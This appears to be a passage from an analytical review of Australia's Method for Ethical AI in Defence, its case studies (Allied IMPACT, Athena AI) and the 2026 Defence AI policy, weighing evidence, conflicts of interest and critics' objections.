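| Column | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Design the screen that shows an aircraft's likely identity |
| Ethical issue | Governance: confidence |
| Risk | High |
| Actions | Show evidence against the leading answer; test crews with deliberate errors |
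| Timeline | Before sea trials |
| Outcome | Crews reject at least 90% of the deliberate errors |
| Assignee | The project's human factors lead |
| Status | Not started |

The matrix gives somebody a specific job and a deadline, so a manager can see when nobody has dealt with a problem. Its weakness is the risk column. The instructions tell developers to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" if they ignore the issue, not the risk to people outside the project. A fault that endangered airline passengers but was unlikely to delay delivery could therefore receive a low score. The sample row likewise lists the benefit of removing bias from an algorithm as a lower risk to the project, for example through more support from stakeholders.

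If a project's ethical risk is above a threshold, which the method does not specify, its contractor would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). The plan repeats much of the checklist in more detail and must explain how the contractor will answer all five facet questions. It also covers subcontractors, training for operators and maintainers, and when in the design process the contractor will run legal and ethical tests. Some contracts could require a working group to oversee all this. Defence would use the plan to follow the contractor's progress and to prepare for its own work, including Article 36 reviews.

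A LEAPP has more force than a checklist because Defence could write it into a contract. But the Method contains only a draft template, which states that it is not an official Defence document. The template lists an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" among its applicable documents, with four Xs in place of a reference number.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Devitt and colleagues call the workshop data "patchy" and recommend further workshops. Almost half the participants did not use the platform, and the data did not include the speakers' contributions. Consultation after the workshop also shaped the topics. Because Devitt and colleagues do not show which hypotheses led to which topics, readers cannot separate what the participants proposed from what Defence officials added.

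The organisers also influenced the results at the start, by putting hypotheses on the platform before the workshop. They wanted to give people a starting point and show that rough ideas were welcome. Some of the hypotheses were adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines by the engineering body IEEE, and the organisers later used the IEEE's principles to consolidate the framework. "Effectiveness", "transparency" and "accountability" are both IEEE principles and topics in the Method, but this overlap is therefore weak evidence that the participants independently reached the same conclusions as the IEEE.

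The range of participants was wide, but the list of organisations, which includes the Red Cross, has no group devoted to campaigning against autonomous weapons. The Strategist's *Ethical AI for Defence* (2019), written by someone who attended, says the general view was that the ethical issues were "significant but manageable". The writer found this unsurprising given who had sponsored the event. People who thought some of the technology should not exist might have produced different hypotheses, or at least cast more votes against the successful ones.

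Devitt also had a personal interest in the platform. She had led its development at QUT, which owned the intellectual property, and she was chief executive of BetterBeliefs Pty Ltd, which had held a licence to use it since June 2019. The Method includes a full declaration of this interest. DSTG approved the use of the platform, the organisers paid nothing for it, and Devitt told participants about her role and referred commercial enquiries to a colleague.

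These were sensible precautions, but a free trial can still benefit a company. *BetterBeliefs*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, presents the workshop as a case study of the platform. The conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt a particular topic, such as supply chains. It matters more for the claim that the platform produces "more defensible results", because the people who made it had designed or chosen the platform. They did not compare the platform with another method, such as asking a similar group to discuss the same questions without scores.

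### Questions or principles

The cover of the Method states that it does not represent an official position of Defence. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) described it on release as workshop findings that could support the "potential development" of policy. Devitt and colleagues offer questions and topics to consider rather than a single set of principles, because participants had noticed that existing principles could contradict one another.

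*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) cites the Method as the AI ethics principles of Australia's defence institutions, alongside British and American ones. Devitt and her co-authors had disclaimed that status, although they invited the confusion by heading their table of facets "Ethical Principles and Topics".

Taddeo and her co-authors report a common criticism that such principles are too abstract to guide designers. They cite a survey in which software developers who had seen a code of ethics answered questions about ethical problems no differently from those who had not. This finding is a reason to doubt that reading the five facets would change anyone's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against the LEAPP, which would require a contractor to do specific work.

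Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examine the tools directly in a companion article, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*. They object that the Method does not explain how to turn a facet into a system requirement, or specify the wider process that would keep the results honest and repeatable. They conclude that it does not give accountable decision-makers the specific guidance they need.

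The facets need a standard for judging answers as much as principles would, even though they are questions and the Method presents them as the result of one workshop. If two contractors each explained how operators can trust their systems, Defence could not use the Method to decide whether either explanation was good enough.

Taddeo and colleagues also warn of "ethics devolution", in which an institution leaves difficult ethical decisions to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them. The Method partly addresses this by requiring expert advice for both the checklist and the LEAPP. However, the contractor chooses the experts, who may hesitate to recommend an expensive delay.

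Their alternative is an ethics board, independent of the military, with members from civil society, defence and industry. The board would first divide a system's life into stages, from procurement to retirement. It would then interpret each principle according to its purpose, as a court may interpret a constitution, and turn it into requirements for each stage. Where principles conflicted, the board would decide which should take priority for that use of the system. For example, it might tolerate less secrecy from the supplier of a weapon than from that of a logistics tool.

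The board would make the judgements that the Method leaves out, but the published example of its work is hypothetical, and its members would still have to agree. For instance, in the imagined matrix row, the developers wrote that crews should reject 90% of deliberate errors. The matrix has a column for that target, but the Method doesn't help them decide whether 90% is enough for a ship that might fire on an airliner. An independent board could set the figure, and the matrix would record who had to meet it.

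## Case studies of the method and Australian defence policy

Devitt co-wrote two studies that apply the Method to particular systems. One examines a hypothetical future command system for uncrewed vehicles, and the other follows a company that was building a tool to help soldiers avoid unlawful attacks. Neither study measured operators' trust, their errors or the results of their decisions. In March 2026 Defence published its own AI policy, which addresses many of the same concerns through obligations rather than questions.

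### One operator and 17 vehicles

In *Case Study*, the first formal application of the Method, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) looked for ethical risks in a system that would let one person command many uncrewed vehicles at once. They based the system on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. In a 2018 exercise, a single operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the operator was potentially doing the work of 68 people.

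The operator picks a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. One module checks plans against airspace rules, and another takes the operator through nine steps before the release of a weapon. The developers never meant to deploy Allied IMPACT, so the study considered a hypothetical successor that armed forces could use. This successor would also track the operator's eyes and voice, estimate the operator's workload, and take over some tasks when the operator seemed overloaded.

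One person carried out the study in about eight weeks, drawing on documents, a demonstration and interviews with six experts, including Devitt and Shanahan. It examined the imagined system under each of the Method's 20 topics and turned the most serious risks into seven scenarios. The authors adapted the Method's checklist but did not use the risk matrix or the LEAPP, and their version had no step for verification and validation.

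The most concrete problems arose in the 2018 exercise. Operators missed information because the screen gave no alert. The weapons module failed to update during an engagement, and another module described an engagement that the weapons module did not appear to have approved. When several engagements were under way, operators could not always tell which one the weapons module was referring to. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that a mistake here could leave an operator liable for war crimes.

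The operators had already reported these faults, so the Method did not uncover them. It was more useful for questions that operators were unlikely to raise. Under the topic of data subjects, for example, the authors noticed that the system had recorded its operators, and that the exercise report did not make clear whether they had consented to further use of the recordings.

In one scenario, a ground robot enters a building and finds toys and children's books. The software classifies the people inside as probably children but gives no confidence rating, while soldiers nearby think they are enemy fighters. The commander assumes the software is right and chooses tear gas over lethal force, but the occupants are fighters and inflict casualties. This is a good example of uncalibrated trust, but as in Devitt's example of the tank and the false surveillance feed, the outcome is a poor guide to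 whether the decision was justified. If there had been children inside, the same choice on the same evidence would have spared them.

In another scenario, the software classifies a tired operator as overloaded, starts to assign vehicles itself and shortens the notices on her screen. It is programmed not to reassign vehicles that she has already sent out, so it picks less and less suitable ones, and several missions fail. She believes that she would have done better without help. The software has reduced both her control and her information, but the failures may still count against her, which would make her a moral crumple zone. In a related scenario, an operator loses a promotion because the eye tracker records an involuntary eye movement as inattention.

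The paper recommends that Defence write policies on accountability, training and data. It discusses two models of accountability. Defence could spread responsibility across everyone who contributed to a decision, which would give designers a reason to think about ethical risk early but might also expose them to unfair blame. Or it could treat the operator as the commander of the machines. This fits the military hierarchy, but an operator who does the work of 68 people may then need a higher rank and much more training. The paper also raises the possibility that many low-risk decisions could add up to a serious one, in which case a person should have to approve the next step after a set number of decisions.

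Their summary describes "critical policy gaps" in Defence. But they did not have time to examine its existing policies thoroughly, and they concede that some may already deal with these issues.

The case study calls the Method comprehensive and effective, but this praise carries less weight than the criticisms because Devitt was lead author of the Method and a co-author of the study. The study recommends adding a glossary, a guidebook with worked examples, and a quick rating of each topic from 1 to 3 so that a small team could start with the worst risks. It also describes the law facet as too narrow and recommends fuller treatment of data, security and people's ability to contest a decision. Devitt later led the Responsible AI for Defence (RAID) Toolkit, which builds on the Method.

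The study shows that one analyst can use the 20 topics to produce a long list of plausible risks in two months, but not how many of those risks the analyst would have found without the Method. Nobody tested the scenarios on operators or built the system, so it is also unknown whether the list would have led to a better design.

### Athena AI

The second study concerns software in development. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence: A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems* (Roberson, Bornstein, Liivoja and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, a tool from an Australian company of the same name. It looks for people and objects that soldiers may not attack, using signs of surrender or injury and protected symbols such as the red cross, and alerts the operator when it finds them. It also shows how likely a weapon's blast is to cause damage nearby. This matters most when the target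 is a vehicle moving through a city, because the people and buildings at risk keep changing.

The project had legal advice from the start. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which people had to make hard decisions with limited intelligence, and outside experts reviewed the scenarios. The developers used them to plan the screen and work out which rules the software would have to follow. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then joined the developers in workshops on how to express the law of armed conflict in code. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of changes in the law and the AI's performance.

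The engineers also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute, to consider what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. They entered the risks in an ethical risk matrix, which they reviewed at every project milestone.

According to Roberson and colleagues, this work changed how the company trained the AI. The team can now trace each neural network to its training data, its settings and its results on footage not used in training. Operators can see the system's confidence levels, and people remain responsible for the decision to attack. But the paper does not compare the product with an earlier version, and good engineers also keep records of training data for technical reasons, so readers cannot tell which features the company would have added without this work.

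The case is also not a clean trial of the Method, because the project began in 2018 and held its workshops in 2019, two years before the Method appeared, and some of the Method's tools came out of the project. The case therefore shows where those tools came from and that one company found them workable, but not how well they would work for a company that had no part in designing them. Stephen Bornstein, one of the authors, worked for Athena AI, and four others, including Devitt, worked for TAS, which had helped to design the product's legal and ethical support. They report, without giving evidence, that the project created a "genuine ethics-focused culture". They also report a commercial result, that the company's reputation brought it new business.

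Evidence is missing on how operators behave when they have the tool. Athena AI looks for reasons not to attack, so the lack of a warning means only that it has found none. Suppose that an operator working alone overlooks 10 out of every 100 protected people, and the software overlooks 5. If the operator keeps checking as carefully as before and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person in only 1 of 200 cases. If the operator treats the lack of a warning as clearance and stops checking, the rate rises to 5 in 100. In smoke or darkness, where the software might miss 20 in 100, this operator would do worse than with no software.

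These figures are invented, but they show why testing the classifier cannot establish whether the tool protects civilians. A trial would have to compare operators with and without the tool, including in conditions where it performs badly. The paper mentions an independent human factors evaluation by DSTG but reports no results.

### What Defence now requires

Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that ethical design takes companies time and money. They suggest it will spread only if it is mandated, for instance in the rules for buying and testing equipment. When Devitt and Copeland surveyed the field in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (2022), a chapter dated November 2021, there was no Defence-wide framework for AI. The Navy, Army and Air Force had each published short statements on ethics, and the Method was only a technical report.

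The government held that a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons would be premature and that existing law was enough if states obeyed it. Devitt and Copeland emphasise the demands of that law. For example, to carry out a thorough Article 36 review, Australia has to ensure that operators understand a weapon's limits and the likely consequences of using it. They also report that in 2015 a Senate committee was "not convinced" that existing law should be the only control on autonomous weapons, and recommended that Australia support international efforts to regulate them.

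In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence released its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The policy applies to AI for both combat and office work, from research to retirement. It requires AI to be lawful, follow five principles, and have controls in proportion to its risks. The table compares the policy with the Method's facets.

| Facet | Nearest obligation in the policy | Main difference from the Method |
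|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | An identifiable "Accountable Officer" at each stage, with every handover documented | Gives an answer where the Method asks a question |
| Governance | Testing, reviews after incidents, and a suitable "control model" for how people and the AI interact | Makes one official responsible for the choice of control model |
| Trust | Reliable and secure performance in well-defined uses; design that allows people to detect and correct bias | Omits supply chains, sovereign capability and the reuse of personnel data |
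| Law | Compliance with domestic law, humanitarian law and human rights law; early legal advice on weapons | Broader, but omits protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation |
| Traceability | A traceable relationship between an AI's inputs and outputs; records of risks and delegations | Binding, but "traceable" has no definition |

The policy's greatest advance is on responsibility. Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and each official remains accountable for their own contribution. This combines the two models that Gaetjens and colleagues had considered. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers, such as capability managers, are responsible for a whole system, so an inquiry could at least question someone besides the operator. But the policy does not explain how much an operator must understand before it is fair to blame them, or which decisions a machine may make alone.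 Both were among the questions that Gaetjens and colleagues gave Defence.

Governance permits control models ranging from direct human oversight to teams of machines that work with each other, which is more flexibility than campaigners for human control would like. The Accountable Officer must choose a model that suits the technology. Another principle, which has no corresponding facet, requires staff to consider how each use of AI could affect people.

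These similarities are not evidence that Devitt's work influenced the policy. The document lists sources including the government's 2019 AI ethics framework, its 2024 policy for the public service and several international declarations, but mentions neither the Method nor the RAID Toolkit. Devitt and her co-authors had compared the Method with the same 2019 framework, so a common source may explain part of the overlap.

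### Criticisms of the policy

*Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (The Conversation, 2026) describes the policy as more like a statement of intent and argues that the challenge is to put it into practice. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, illustrates this challenge with a scenario in which an ally's AI recommends a strike with a reported confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander has never met the analysts behind the recommendation and does not know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's, because Australia has not published one for this situation.

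The author proposes that units write their own procedures in the meantime. An operator would read out the AI's confidence, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item. The legal officer would have a script of five questions, such as whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Officers would have only six seconds per question if they had thirty seconds in total, so they would have to do most of the work before the recommendation arrived. Devitt's advance control directives might help with this.

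A policy that covers both payroll software and missiles can hardly include a procedure for a single strike, and the article acknowledges that more detailed doctrine is coming. Its main criticism is that a commander may have to use such a system before that doctrine exists.

The traceability rule has drawn the opposite criticism, that it is too strict. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) concerns electronic warfare systems that jam the radio links of enemy drones. The newest systems learn from each encounter, and their models can change by the hour. The author, whose company works on such systems, argues that nobody can trace how these models turn inputs into outputs, and that officials who are personally accountable will refuse to field them. The author proposes basing accountability on the quality of testing and supervision instead,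 as the military judges soldiers by whether they acted reasonably.

This objection depends on what "traceable" means. If it means following a signal through every parameter of a neural network, even the developers of the leading AI models cannot comply. Many systems can comply if it means keeping a record of the inputs, outputs and model version. Athena AI's developers can already trace each network to its training data.

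A jammer that learns in the field is a harder case, because it would have to save a new version each time it changed. Even then, tests of one version might reveal little about how the next would behave. This is a problem for the author's solution as well as the policy, since testing before deployment cannot cover what the system learns later. One solution would be to test limits that learning cannot alter, such as the jammer's maximum power and the frequencies it may use. The policy already calls for controls in proportion to the consequences, so Defence could accept such limits for a jammer and still require more for a missile. Defence would need to state this explicitly, because the traceability principle has no exception for unarmed systems.

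The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) raises concerns about speed instead. It proposes that AI-assisted decisions wait for human review at certain points in a crisis, and that the most important decisions be audited. These pauses would suit a decision to put forces on alert, but a jammer that had to wait for review would be useless against a drone seconds away.

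### Whether to build such weapons

These critics all accept that Australia should use military AI. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) raises a more basic objection to the research behind such AI. The article examines American, British and Australian defence documents and argues that talk of trust and ethics pushes political questions aside. Once "trusted" autonomous systems become the goal, people discuss how to design them well and stop asking whom armed forces will use them against and for what purpose. The article builds on Maja Zehfuss's argument that appeals to ethics have helped to legitimise war and even made it more violent.

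The article discusses the Method and Athena AI, and quotes Devitt's interview remark that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie". It finds that official documents similarly present their own side as ethical and its adversaries as less scrupulous. It also notes that Australian plans tend to assume future systems will be trustworthy. The 2026 policy fits part of this account, since it describes public trust as critical to gaining the benefits of AI. On that view, trust is partly a means of getting the technology adopted.

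But the documents analysed closely in the article were chosen because they used the language of trust prominently, so they cannot show how common that language is. The article also acknowledges that it has not shown how such language affects military practice or policy. Showing that research on trust displaces debate about purpose would require evidence that the debate shrank where the research grew. Some evidence suggests that the debate has survived in Australia. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published in a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether the military AI race is as inevitable as people often claim and, if it is, what that would entitle policymakers to do.

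The best reply on Devitt's behalf is that Parliament and voters should decide whether Australia has autonomous weapons and which wars it fights, but engineers and ethicists can still reduce the harm from the weapons it does have. A tool that spots a surrendering soldier is worth having even in an unjust war. If researchers refused to work on safety until these political questions were settled, the delay could harm civilians.

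This is a good defence of the individual researcher, but it is less convincing for the institutions. The government funded TAS to build capability, and an Article 36 review considers only the legality of a weapon, so it can't reject one for being unwise. Defence's policy governs how its staff use AI, while others decide which wars to fight. If much more public money goes to expertise on how to build these systems than to independent advice on whether to build them, Parliament will hear more about how to build them, even if no researcher intends this.
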